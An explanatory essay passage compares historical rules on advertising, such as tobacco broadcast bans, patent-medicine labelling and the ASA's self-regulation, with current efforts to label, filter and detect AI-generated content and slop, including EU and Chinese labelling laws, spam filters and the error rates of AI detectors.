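Studies comparing countries disagree about bans on tobacco advertising. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka concluded in 2000 that comprehensive bans reduced smoking but partial ones did little, because companies moved their advertising elsewhere. In 2003, Jon Nelson found no effect after allowing for other changes in smoking trends. American spending supports Saffer and Chaloupka's conclusion about partial bans. Tobacco companies spent about $361 million on advertising and promotion in 1970 and $252 million in 1971, but $491 million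 in 1975.

Cigarette companies may have gained at first from the ban on their broadcast commercials. Anderson notes that a ban can raise an industry's profits if its advertising mostly moves customers from one brand to another. In 1969 the companies offered to withdraw their commercials if Congress protected them from competition law, so that they could all stop together.

In the short run, airing replies to cigarette commercials probably worked better than removing both the commercials and the replies. Most television commercials have little effect on sales, and smokers already knew the brands, but a dying actor told them something the commercials left out. The best policy would probably have been to ban the commercials and keep the replies, which would have required another source of funding or a new legal duty on stations to air them.

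### Places in a feed

A social media feed has no fixed amount of airtime, and nobody needs a licence to post AI content. But a person who looks at 200 posts a day still sees about 200 if the number of uploads grows tenfold. The platform's ranking system determines which posts those are, so a place in the feed is scarce in much the same way as a minute of prime time.

Suppose 40 of those 200 posts are AI-generated, and the ranking system picks posts at random. If AI uploads increase tenfold while human uploads stay the same, the number of AI posts in the feed rises to about 143. With a limit of one AI post in ten, the number stays at 20. Additional AI posts would replace other AI posts instead of human ones. The limit would protect users without stopping anyone from publishing.

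A limit on AI-generated posts would be harder to enforce than a limit on commercials. A station knows which items are commercials because somebody paid for them, whereas a platform has to work out which posts are AI-generated. Outsiders can check a station's compliance by timing its commercials, but they can't check a platform's the same way because every user sees a different feed. A platform could apply the limit only to accounts that post in bulk, to avoid restricting careful work made with AI.

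Anti-smoking messages are a less useful model. They countered one claim, made to everyone about one kind of product, while AI can produce thousands of different claims for different readers. Replies to those claims also take up space in the feed, so they can reduce persuasion but add slightly to the excess of content.

Free speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969 largely because frequencies were scarce, and five years later it refused to let a state impose a similar duty on newspapers. Krattenmaker and Powe (1994), in *Regulating Broadcast Programming*, argue that broadcasters should have had the same freedom as the press, but Hoover argued in a 1925 speech, quoted by Radio Survivor, that there are "two parties to freedom of the air", one of them the listener. If scarce attention justified government control of feeds,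 however, it would also justify control of newspapers, whose readers have limited time too. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally protected speech, though it left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An American law limiting AI posts would therefore be at serious risk in court.

Other countries have more room to act. In the UK, Ofcom is introducing rules to make public service broadcasters' apps and programmes easier to find on smart televisions, according to MediaGuru. These rules are already a form of control over ranking, but favouring a short list of known broadcasters is much simpler than judging billions of posts.

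Platforms could also limit AI content voluntarily, but they have less reason to do so than television networks have to limit commercials. Commercials drive viewers away from programmes the network paid for. AI posts cost a platform almost nothing, and if they keep people scrolling, the platform can sell more advertising beside them. It loses money only if users get bored or annoyed and spend less time there. Snapchat's decision to stop recommending wholly AI-generated videos suggests that at least one company sees this as a real risk. A platform that acts alone may lose users who enjoy such videos to its rivals, which makes an industry-wide limit attractive. But American platforms that agreed on one could face the same legal challenge that the broadcasters' code did.

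## Truth and disclosure rules, from patent medicines to AI labels

A station can keep to twelve minutes of commercials an hour and still broadcast false ones. Governments and the advertising trade dealt with honesty separately, through two kinds of rule. Truth rules forbid false claims. Disclosure rules make senders reveal something about a message, such as who paid for it, and leave the audience to decide how much to believe. Laws that require labels on AI content are disclosure rules, although people often hope they will also stop deception.

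### Patent medicines and the newspapers

American newspapers had good reason not to investigate patent medicine makers, who were among their biggest advertisers. Many advertising contracts also let the maker cancel if the state passed a law restricting the medicines. The journalist Mark Sullivan exposed these clauses in the magazine *Collier's* in November 1905. A month earlier, *Collier's* had begun "The Great American Fraud", a series by Samuel Hopkins Adams about the medicines themselves. Adams reported that Peruna, a best-selling remedy for catarrh, was more than a quarter alcohol, and that a one-dollar bottle cost 15 to 18 cents to make.

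In June 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which made manufacturers name alcohol, opiates, cocaine and several other dangerous drugs on the label and banned false statements there. The act did not cover newspaper advertisements, so a maker could remove a claim from the bottle and keep printing it in the paper. In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the law further, ruling in a case about a supposed cancer cure that the ban covered false claims about a medicine's ingredients but not about its effects. Congress extended the ban to false claims about curing disease the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, which was difficult when he said he believed in his product.

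The duty to name ingredients may have achieved more. The historian David Musto, in *The American Disease*, repeats an estimate that sales of medicines containing opiates fell by about a third once labels named the opiates. Adams's articles appeared at about the same time, so the decline can't be credited to the labels alone. But the information was easy to act on, because a mother who saw "morphine" on a baby's soothing syrup could buy something else.

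### Why honest advertisers wanted rules

Suppose a remedy sold by post costs $1. It is worth $1.50 to the buyer if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, and readers can't tell which from the advertisement. When 80 genuine sellers and 20 frauds advertise, the average purchase is worth $1.20, so buying makes sense. If the number of frauds rises to 60, the average purchase is worth only 86 cents, and sensible readers stop buying, even from the 80 genuine sellers.

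The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Readers' trust is a shared resource, much like attention in Anderson and de Palma's model. Each fraudulent advertiser uses up some of the trust that all advertisers rely on and pays nothing for it.

In 1911 the advertising trade magazine *Printers' Ink* published a model state law, drafted by the lawyer Harry Nims, that made it a crime to publish an advertisement containing an untrue, deceptive or misleading statement of fact. Prosecutors did not have to prove intent, so its terms were stricter than those of the law Congress passed a year later. Most states eventually adopted the model law or a weaker version, but they seldom prosecuted anyone. Local committees of advertising clubs did more of the enforcement, by investigating complaints and putting pressure on offenders, and they grew into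 the Better Business Bureaus.

Advertisers hoped that policing themselves would head off stricter laws as well as protect trust. The model statute left them free to exaggerate as long as they avoided statements of fact, so a grocer could still call his coffee the best in the world.

Federal law at first protected competitors rather than customers. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1922 the Supreme Court let it act against a firm that sold underwear as wool when some of it was only a tenth wool, because the false labels took business from honest manufacturers. But in 1931 the Court threw out an order against the maker of an obesity remedy, because the agency had not shown that the advertising hurt any competitor. On that reasoning, the agency might have been unable to act against a trade in which every seller lied. In 1938, 32 years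 after the law on medicine labels, Congress banned deceptive practices whether or not they harmed a competitor, and specifically outlawed false advertisements for food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics.

### How the trade polices itself

Britain's advertising industry set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962, while a government committee was considering whether consumers needed more protection. It first covered print, posters and other advertising outside broadcasting. A levy of 0.1 percent on most advertising spending pays for it, so an advertiser who spends £1,000 contributes £1. A case goes through these steps:

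1. Someone complains. One complaint is enough, and it costs nothing.
2. The ASA asks the advertiser for evidence, which the advertiser should have had before making the claim. The complainant doesn't have to prove the claim false.
3. A council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, rules on the case. The ASA publishes the ruling with the advertiser's name.
4. If the advertiser carries on, the industry asks newspapers, poster companies and websites to refuse the advertisement. Royal Mail can withdraw its discount for bulk post.
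5. If that fails too, the ASA refers the advertiser to Trading Standards officers, who can go to court. For broadcast advertising, it can refer the station to Ofcom.

Most cases never reach the last step because well-known companies dislike bad publicity and need somewhere to advertise. American evidence suggests that the publicity alone is expensive. In 1981, the economist Sam Peltzman found that companies lost a noticeable part of their stock market value when the Federal Trade Commission accused them of false advertising.

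Neither pressure affects a sender with no reputation to protect. A ruling against the pharmacy that the Storm botnet advertised would have embarrassed nobody, and the pharmacy's owners could have reopened it under another name the same day. They also didn't need a newspaper or poster company to carry their messages. A website that publishes AI-written reviews on its own pages is in a similar position, but it still depends on a search engine for readers and on advertising companies for income.

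Investigations can also take weeks, while a seller with a language model can rewrite an advertisement in seconds. The ASA now looks for problems itself instead of waiting for complaints. It reported that in 2024 advertisers changed or withdrew about 34,000 advertisements, more than nine in ten of them after it used its own AI system to search for breaches. This works well against legitimate companies that carelessly break a rule, since an email is often enough to stop them.

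### Paying for cheap postage with honesty

Truth rules don't help a reader who mistakes an accurate advertisement for a reporter's independent judgement. Nineteenth-century newspapers sold "reading notices", advertisements laid out like news stories. In August 1912 Congress required publications that used the second-class postal rate to label as an "advertisement" any article or editorial they had been paid to print. They also had to publish the names of their owners and editors.

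Second-class postage was a cent a pound, far less than it cost the Post Office to carry the papers. Publishers sued over the law against disguised advertisements, arguing that it violated the freedom of the press. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1913 as a condition of the cheap rate. A publisher could still disguise advertisements, but would lose the subsidy.

Congress applied the same idea to broadcasting. The Radio Act of 1927 made stations announce who had paid for a programme, and the Communications Act of 1934 kept the rule. Record companies easily evaded it in the 1950s by secretly paying disc jockeys to play their songs, often without the station's knowledge. Congress responded in 1960 by requiring people who gave or took such payments to tell the station, so that the station could tell its listeners.

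In each case the government gave the publisher or station a subsidy or a licence, and in return asked it to be honest about who was speaking. This bargain doesn't apply to people who receive no such benefit. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, in a case about a woman who had handed out her own leaflets opposing a school tax.

People who post on social media have neither a subsidy nor a licence. The Federal Trade Commission has required them to disclose payments on a different ground, that hiding a payment is deceptive. An influencer whom a manufacturer pays to praise a face cream has to disclose the payment. This argument works less well for AI, because a reader who doesn't know that software wrote an accurate product description has not obviously been cheated.

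### AI labelling law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest labelling duties outside China. They are in the European Commission's *Article 50*, which divides them between providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the people and organisations that use them in their work:

- Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
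- Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell the audience when realistic pictures, audio or video are deepfakes.
- Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

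These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the marking duty for those systems began on 2 December. The regulation also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not concern labels, until December 2027 or August 2028.

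Most of the material that people call slop needs no visible label under these rules. Deepfakes need one, but a deepfake has to look authentic, so a cartoon about a ginger cat doesn't count. Some text published to inform the public also needs a label, but an AI-written sales email usually isn't published for that purpose. The email's text should carry a machine-readable mark, which the recipient won't see. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the act doesn't cover personal use, even by someone who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. A person who regularly earns money that way has to label them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

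The exception for reviewed text applies only if the reviewer knows the subject and examines the substance. Correcting the spelling isn't enough. This limit is sensible, because a newspaper that checks an AI draft and is legally responsible for it gives readers most of what they need. A site that publishes a thousand unreviewed AI articles a day still has to label those about politics or health.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the code generally requires both signed data attached to the file and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is reliable enough. Text is the hardest to mark because it loses attached data when someone copies it into an email, and the law firm notes that robust ways of marking it remain limited. AI translations and grammar corrections need no mark,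 but AI summaries do.

The Commission's guidelines come closest to the old broadcasting rule in how they treat AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf. Faegre Drinker explains that an agent dealing with a person must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it represents. A sales agent that introduces itself only as an "assistant" doesn't comply. Under the guidelines, most advertising deepfakes also need full disclosure, including AI pictures that make a product look different from the real thing.

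### China and the American states

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and apply to far more everyday content. They require visible labels for users and hidden ones in the file's data, which platforms have to check, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI labeling measures and mandatory national standards take effect September 1* (2025) says that people who post AI content must declare it. Platforms then classify a post as confirmed AI if it has a hidden label, possible AI if only its author has declared it, and suspected AI if it only shows traces of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) adds that nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label, or supply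 tools for doing so.

Chinese regulators have enforced AI labelling rules against both users and platforms. One campaign penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). In April 2026 the regulator punished three platforms for not following the rules, according to China Daily (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a wider campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items by September.

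These numbers show that the government is trying to enforce its rules, but they don't measure what share of AI content carries a label. They also combine missing labels with impersonation, vulgarity and "false information", a category that the government can use against its critics. A democracy could copy the labelling system without that category, though it would probably have less power over the platforms.

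The United States has no general federal law on AI labels, and the states have concentrated on advertising. A New York law signed in December 2025 and effective June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which are computer-generated figures that look like real people. Advertisers who knew about the performer face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while hiding that it is a bot.

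By the end of 2025, more than half of U.S. states had laws on AI in political advertisements. Some require a disclaimer, while others ban deceptive deepfakes shortly before an election. The bans are harder to defend in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and another that restricted its distribution. The case did not involve a separate California law that requires campaign committees to disclose AI in their own advertisements. Those disclosures resemble the "paid for by" notices that American campaigns already use.

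### What labels do to an audience

A label can change whether people believe a message, whether it persuades them, or what they think of the sender. Experiments have found different results for each.

In a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed that people considered headlines less accurate, and were less willing to share them, when they were labelled as AI-generated. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants took the label to mean that AI had done all the work, with no journalist involved. A vague label can therefore mislead readers even when the publisher is honest.

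Persuasion seems harder to reduce with labels. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference. A good argument for a policy remains good whoever wrote it, whereas readers of a headline have to trust that somebody checked the facts.

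*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about senders. In the study, 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons each named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. The descriptions differed in whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would talk to them, and in whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table gives the average changes on seven-point scales.

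| Answer | Effect of using AI, US | Effect of using AI, UK | Effect of aiming to persuade, US | Effect of aiming to persuade, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.23 |
| Feels like a threat to my freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
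| Would avoid the campaign in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Thinks worse of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

Using AI made the campaign less acceptable by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, and damaged the organisation's reputation at least as much as openly trying to persuade people did. People who already saw AI as risky generally reacted more strongly. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade to reinforce each other. In Britain they partly overlapped instead, so using AI hurt a campaign less if it was already trying to persuade people.

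Yet disclosure did not make people less willing to talk to the chatbot. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded to it somewhat more favourably than others did, perhaps because arguing with a machine is less awkward. The participants only read a description, so the study can't show how they would respond to an actual text message, and people often put up with practices they say they dislike.

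Knowing who is behind a message may matter more than knowing what software produced it. In a 2013 experiment on attack advertisements, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that viewers supported the attacked candidate more when they learned who had funded the group behind the ad. That information gives viewers a reason to discount the message. A campaign could comply with an AI labeling rule and still hide its donors, so the European rule for agents is better designed than a label that mentions only AI.

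These studies' findings matter only if people notice the label. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found in 2016 that fewer than one participant in ten recognised an online article as advertising, although it carried a disclosure. The 1912 law's requirement that publishers mark paid articles "plainly" is just as important for articles read on a phone.

### Will dishonest senders label anything?

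A fraudster who imitates a bank's staff won't announce that the voice is artificial. The evidence from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggests that even honest senders lose goodwill when they disclose their use of AI. A campaign with a reputation to protect has to weigh that loss against the scandal if someone later exposes its undisclosed use of AI. An anonymous sender has only the loss of goodwill to consider, and can avoid it by staying silent.

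Platform rules can strengthen or weaken the incentive to disclose AI use. Qué!'s *Meta, YouTube y el resto de plataformas declaran la guerra* (2026) describes large platforms combining mandatory AI labels with lower reach and less advertising income for synthetic content. If a truthful label halves a video's audience, its maker has a strong reason to leave it off. According to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Chinese platform RedNote instead penalizes nondisclosure by labeling AI posts whose authors didn't declare them and restricting the distribution of those posts. Authors who declare their use of AI avoid that penalty, so they benefit from disclosure as long as RedNote detects enough undeclared posts.

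Another answer is to put the duty to mark AI output on the company that supplies the AI, as Europe and China both do. A spammer who uses a popular chatbot would then send marked text without having to cooperate. That should work against careless senders, who produce much of the slop. It won't stop a determined sender, who can run a freely available model on his own computer and remove any marking code. European law doesn't exempt such models, but enforcing it against an anonymous user would be harder.

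A labelling duty also makes cases easier to prosecute. Once someone has identified the sender, prosecutors only have to prove that AI generated the video and that the label is missing, not that the video is false or that its maker meant to deceive anyone. The 1912 postal law had the same advantage over the law on false cures.

### Does unlabelled content gain credibility?

If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may assume that anything without one is genuine. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found something similar for false news and called it the implied truth effect. With no labels, participants would have considered sharing 29.8 percent of false stories. When the researchers labelled some of the false stories, participants would have considered sharing 16.1 percent of the labelled ones and 36.2 percent of the unlabelled ones.

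On those figures, a platform that labelled three-quarters of false stories would reduce overall sharing from 29.8 to about 21 percent. If it labelled only one in five, sharing would rise to about 32 percent. The break-even point is labelling a little under a third of false stories. The 32 percent estimate is probably too high, because readers who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

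The same reasoning applies to AI labels. Suppose half of all posts are AI-generated. If one AI post in five has a label, an unlabelled post still has a 44 percent chance of being AI, so a reader learns almost nothing from the missing label. If nine in ten AI posts have labels, the chance falls to 9 percent. Readers would then be right to trust most unlabelled posts, and the few people who evade the rule would benefit from that trust. The first objection is therefore most serious when compliance is poor, and the second when it is good.

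Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy, which was to label true stories as true. Participants would then have shared only 26.9 percent of the unlabelled false stories, less than when no stories had labels. An unlabelled story now looked unchecked instead of approved. The equivalent for pictures and video would be a signed record of where a file came from, which would give honest photographers a reason to label their own work. A signed record would suit text less well, since a person can sign an article that a machine wrote.

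## Filtering messages by their content

Fraudsters won't label their messages, but a content filter doesn't need the sender's cooperation, because it classifies each message by its words and other features. The first email filters used rules that people wrote by hand, such as blocking any message with "Viagra" in the subject line. Spammers could change a spelling faster than anyone could write a new rule, and a rule that suited most people would block mail that a pharmacist wanted.

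### A filter that learns from examples

In 1998 Mehran Sahami and three colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft described a filter that worked out its own rules from messages people had already sorted into junk and wanted mail. The programmer Paul Graham popularised a simpler version in his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*. Both used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in. Written in terms of odds, it is a string of multiplications:

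odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for one word × ratio for the next word × …

A word's ratio is how often it appears in spam divided by how often it appears in wanted mail.

Suppose the filter starts with even odds that a message is spam, or 1. The message contains "refinance", which is ten times as common in this woman's spam as in her wanted mail, so the odds rise to 10. It also contains her brother's name, which is fifty times as common in her wanted mail, so the odds fall to 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2. Those are odds of one to five, so the probability of spam is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent. The filter delivers the message, which a ban on the word "refinance" would have blocked.

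The result also depends on the starting odds. If four in five of the messages she receives are spam, the filter should start with odds of 4 to 1, and the same message ends up with odds of 0.8 to 1, or a 44 percent probability of being spam.

The multiplication treats words as independent, but a message that mentions refinancing probably mentions a mortgage too. The filter therefore counts some evidence twice and becomes overconfident, though it usually still classifies the message correctly.

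The right threshold for rejecting a message depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false positive is a wanted message that a filter wrongly rejects, and losing a job offer is much worse than seeing an advertisement for pills. Sahami and colleagues therefore treated a message as junk only if the probability was above 99.9 percent, which makes sense for someone who thinks losing a wanted message is 999 times as bad as seeing a junk one. Graham also biased his filter against false positives, by counting every word in wanted mail twice. On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and wrongly blocked none. One of its best clues was "ff0000", the web code for bright red text, which few people would have thought to include in a handwritten rule.

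One programmer's inbox was an easy test because spammers didn't know what his friends wrote to him about. A provider that filters for millions of people has to use words that are more or less typical of everyone's mail.

### The spam button and its abuse

Filters go out of date without fresh examples, which users supply by clicking "report spam". Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones, and "watches" appears in two of each. Its ratio is 1, so the word has no effect. Then a gang starts selling fake watches, and users report 100 new messages, 42 of which contain the word. It now appears in 44 of 1,100 spam messages, or 4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent of wanted mail, so its ratio is 20. Clicking "not spam" lowers the ratios of the words in that message. Large providers pool these clicks, so reports from the first few people to receive a new campaign protect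 everyone else.

Spammers responded by misspelling the words that filters recognized, moving their text into pictures and padding messages with words common in wanted mail. Padding can be very effective at first. If a filter calculates odds of 10,000 to 1 that a message is spam, adding ten words that are each three times as common in wanted mail as in spam divides those odds by 59,049 and lowers the estimated probability to 14 percent. In a 2005 study of two kinds of filter, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found that adding 150 words or fewer to each message got half of the blocked spam through.

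Retraining the filters undid much of this. Once users had reported enough padded messages, the harmless words used as padding were as common in spam as in wanted mail and lost their effect. Misspellings such as "V1agra" made spam easier to identify because they rarely appear in other mail. Providers also added software that could read the text in pictures.

Spammers then began faking these clicks, using large numbers of webmail accounts to receive their own spam and mark it "not spam". Yahoo found 1.1 million accounts that did this. Anirudh Ramachandran and colleagues reported in 2011 that the accounts casting false votes were mostly different from those sending the spam, so checks on senders missed them. They looked instead for groups of accounts that repeatedly marked mail from the same senders "not spam", and found tens of thousands of false voters that earlier methods had missed, with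 a false-positive rate of 0.17 percent.

The security company Kaspersky put spam at 82.2 percent of email traffic in 2010 and about 45 percent in 2025, a fall from 4.6 spam messages for every legitimate one to about 0.8. Filters account for only part of the decline, because providers also got better at refusing mail from known bad senders and the authorities shut down several botnets.

Kaspersky's figure stayed between roughly 45 and 49 percent every year from 2022 to 2025, even though by the end of that period AI was writing about half of the spam that Barracuda caught. These figures show no sign that cheap AI writing caused a surge in email. This fits the economics of bulk mail, where writing was already a tiny part of the cost.

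Very little of this spam now reaches people who use a large provider. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If it missed one in a thousand, about 15 million a day would get through, or less than one for every hundred accounts. The true number is probably higher, since Google can count only the spam it eventually recognises.

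### What AI removes and what it adds

Before ChatGPT, filters could rely on spam arriving in many near-identical copies, often in clumsy language and usually with a link to a shop. AI affects each of these signals differently.

Of the signs that filters look for, copied text is the easiest to disguise. Filters used to compute a short fingerprint of each message and block other messages with the same fingerprint. The Storm botnet's templates varied a few words but kept most of the text the same. A language model can write new text for every message, and Hao and colleagues found that spammers were using AI to produce versions of a single message.

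AI also corrects the clumsy language in spam. Suppose a filter checks fifteen words in a message. If each is twice as common in spam as in wanted mail, the odds of spam are 32,768 to 1. If better writing lowers each ratio to 1.2, the odds fall to about 15 to 1, a probability of 94 percent, which is too low for the filter to block the message under Sahami's rule.

Filters can still use links to identify spam, because a spammer who sells something has to tell people where to buy it. A thousand differently worded emails that lead to the same pharmacy are recognisable as one campaign. Fraudsters who ask for a reply don't need a link. Most makers of slop don't either, because a video can earn advertising income as soon as someone watches it. This is one reason email filters have handled AI-generated content better than social media platforms have.

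Some slop makers don't vary their work. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that posted identical or nearly identical videos on synchronised schedules. An old-fashioned search for duplicates could have found many of them.

Against more careful operators, platforms are using AI to compare meaning and behaviour instead of exact wording. At Google, Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describe a system for video platforms that works in several steps:

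1. It groups accounts that probably have the same operator, using technical traces and the timing of their activity.
2. A model condenses the pictures, sound and transcripts of a channel's videos into a short text summary, along with measures such as how quickly the channel uploads.
3. A language model reads the summary and judges whether the channel is repeating a template.
4. The system acts by itself on clear cases and sends ambiguous ones to human reviewers.

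Judging a group of accounts together takes less computing than scanning each video separately. When a new video generator comes out, engineers can retrain a small add-on to the language model instead of the whole model. *The Synthetic Gap*, also from Google, deals with networks whose videos differ too much for software to group them as duplicates. It splits the investigation of their shared behaviour among several AI agents because human investigators can't keep up.

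### Why slop is harder to define than spam

Quality isn't part of the definition of spam, and recipients usually know which messages they asked for. Whether something is slop, however, depends partly on how much care went into it, which an audience has to guess.

Whether a post was made with AI is a poor guide to how much care went into it, which is also the problem with a switch like Pinterest's. Some AI-made posts are worth reading, and people also write worthless ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts, a tenth of them AI-made, and that half of the AI posts and a fifth of the human ones are worthless. A perfect AI detector would remove 500 worthless posts and 500 good ones, and leave 1,800 worthless posts written by people.

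LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, 2026). YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, warned against preconceived notions of what is worth watching, noting that videos of other people playing games once seemed odd and are now mainstream (quoted in Boing Boing, *YouTube cracks down on AI slop*, 2026). The researcher Camille François goes further, saying that platforms can't simply define a category of bad content and delete it, because the trouble lies in the whole information environment (凤凰网, *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了*, 2026, a Chinese retelling of a *New York Times* report).

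Most platforms avoid the problem by applying their existing rules to AI content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found eight, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, that explicitly hold it to the same terms as other posts. They prohibit it for being spam, fraud or impersonation, for example, but not for being AI-generated.

Spotify's music filter also targets conduct. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*, it checks for mass uploads, duplicates with altered details and tracks that last just over 30 seconds, long enough for a play to earn royalties. This approach is sensible because it catches bulk junk whoever made it and leaves a musician free to use AI for a drum part. It will miss a careless song uploaded only once, but a single song does little to fill a catalogue.

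### How often a flag is wrong

Some platforms try to detect AI content itself, and the reliability of a flag depends on how common that content is. The table applies a hypothetical detector, which catches 90 percent of AI items and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones, to 10,000 items in different places. The Deezer share comes from *Dream machine* (2026). *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the share of web pages, which comes from a Pew Research Center study. The Reddit figure is Pangram's.

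| Where | Share that is AI-made | AI items flagged | Human items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New music on Deezer, April 2026 | 44% | 3,960 | 56 | 1.4% |
| Web pages collected in July 2026 | 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Replies on Reddit | about 2% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| A site where AI is rare | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |

The detector is equally good in every row. Where only one item in a hundred is AI-made, the 1 percent of human items it wrongly flags outnumber all the AI items it catches. More than half of its flags on such a site would therefore be wrong, whereas nearly all of them would be right on Deezer. The shares in the first three rows are estimates, since they also come from detectors.

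Early detectors were much worse than this imaginary one. OpenAI's own tool, released in January 2023, caught 26 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. If a tenth of the texts it checked had been written by AI, three-quarters of its flags would have been wrong. OpenAI withdrew it within six months. That year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, probably because the writers used a limited range of common words, as language models tend to.

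The best detectors have improved much. In a 2025 comparison, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were close to zero, even on short passages and on text run through programs designed to hide AI writing. Pangram claims about one false positive in 10,000. At that rate, about 1 percent of its flags would be wrong even if only one item in a hundred were AI-made. If the claim is right, base rates are a strong objection only to less accurate detectors.

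High average accuracy doesn't show who is harmed by a detector's remaining mistakes or what counts as a mistake. The newsletter platform Substack introduced a detector powered by Pangram in July 2026. According to 凤凰网, some writers complained that it flagged posts they had written themselves and didn't distinguish AI help from full AI authorship. If someone writes a post and has AI rearrange the paragraphs, labeling the post either human or AI is partly wrong. Deezer's researchers reported 99.8 percent accuracy for a detector of AI-generated music in a 2024 study, but warned that edited audio could defeat such a detector.

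A single accuracy figure can hide all of this. In May 2026 LinkedIn announced that its slop detector was 94 percent accurate in early tests, but it gave no data on false positives, as *LinkedIn cracks down on AI slop with 94% detection accuracy* (2026) notes. If 6 percent of posts were slop, a program that never flagged anything would also be 94 percent accurate.

Mathur and colleagues report more useful numbers for the language model in their system. Precision is the share of its decisions that were right, and recall is the share of relevant cases it found.

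| Kind of AI content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Acceptable | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Acceptable | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Acceptable | 72% | 95% |

The model was wrong about one in twenty of the channels it flagged. It also missed nearly a third of the sexual content that broke the rules, because the researchers set a high threshold to protect legitimate creators. The gore result is more worrying, because the model should have flagged 28 percent of the channels it passed. Requiring a channel to belong to a suspicious group adds some protection against false positives, but it doesn't help with harmful channels that the model passes.

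### What the platforms have removed

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed over 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. That is a large number for a catalogue of about 100 million, but Spotify did not say how many of the removed tracks were AI-made. Its categories of spam include duplicates and very short tracks, which people could make without AI.

Spotify gave the figure of 75 million removed tracks again in July and October 2026, but it is unclear whether it had removed that many more or was repeating the old total. In October it also said it had dropped more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from its recommendations over the past year (McNeal, 2026, *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*). People can still find those tracks by searching, so if Spotify misjudges one, its maker loses potential listeners but the track stays on the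 service.

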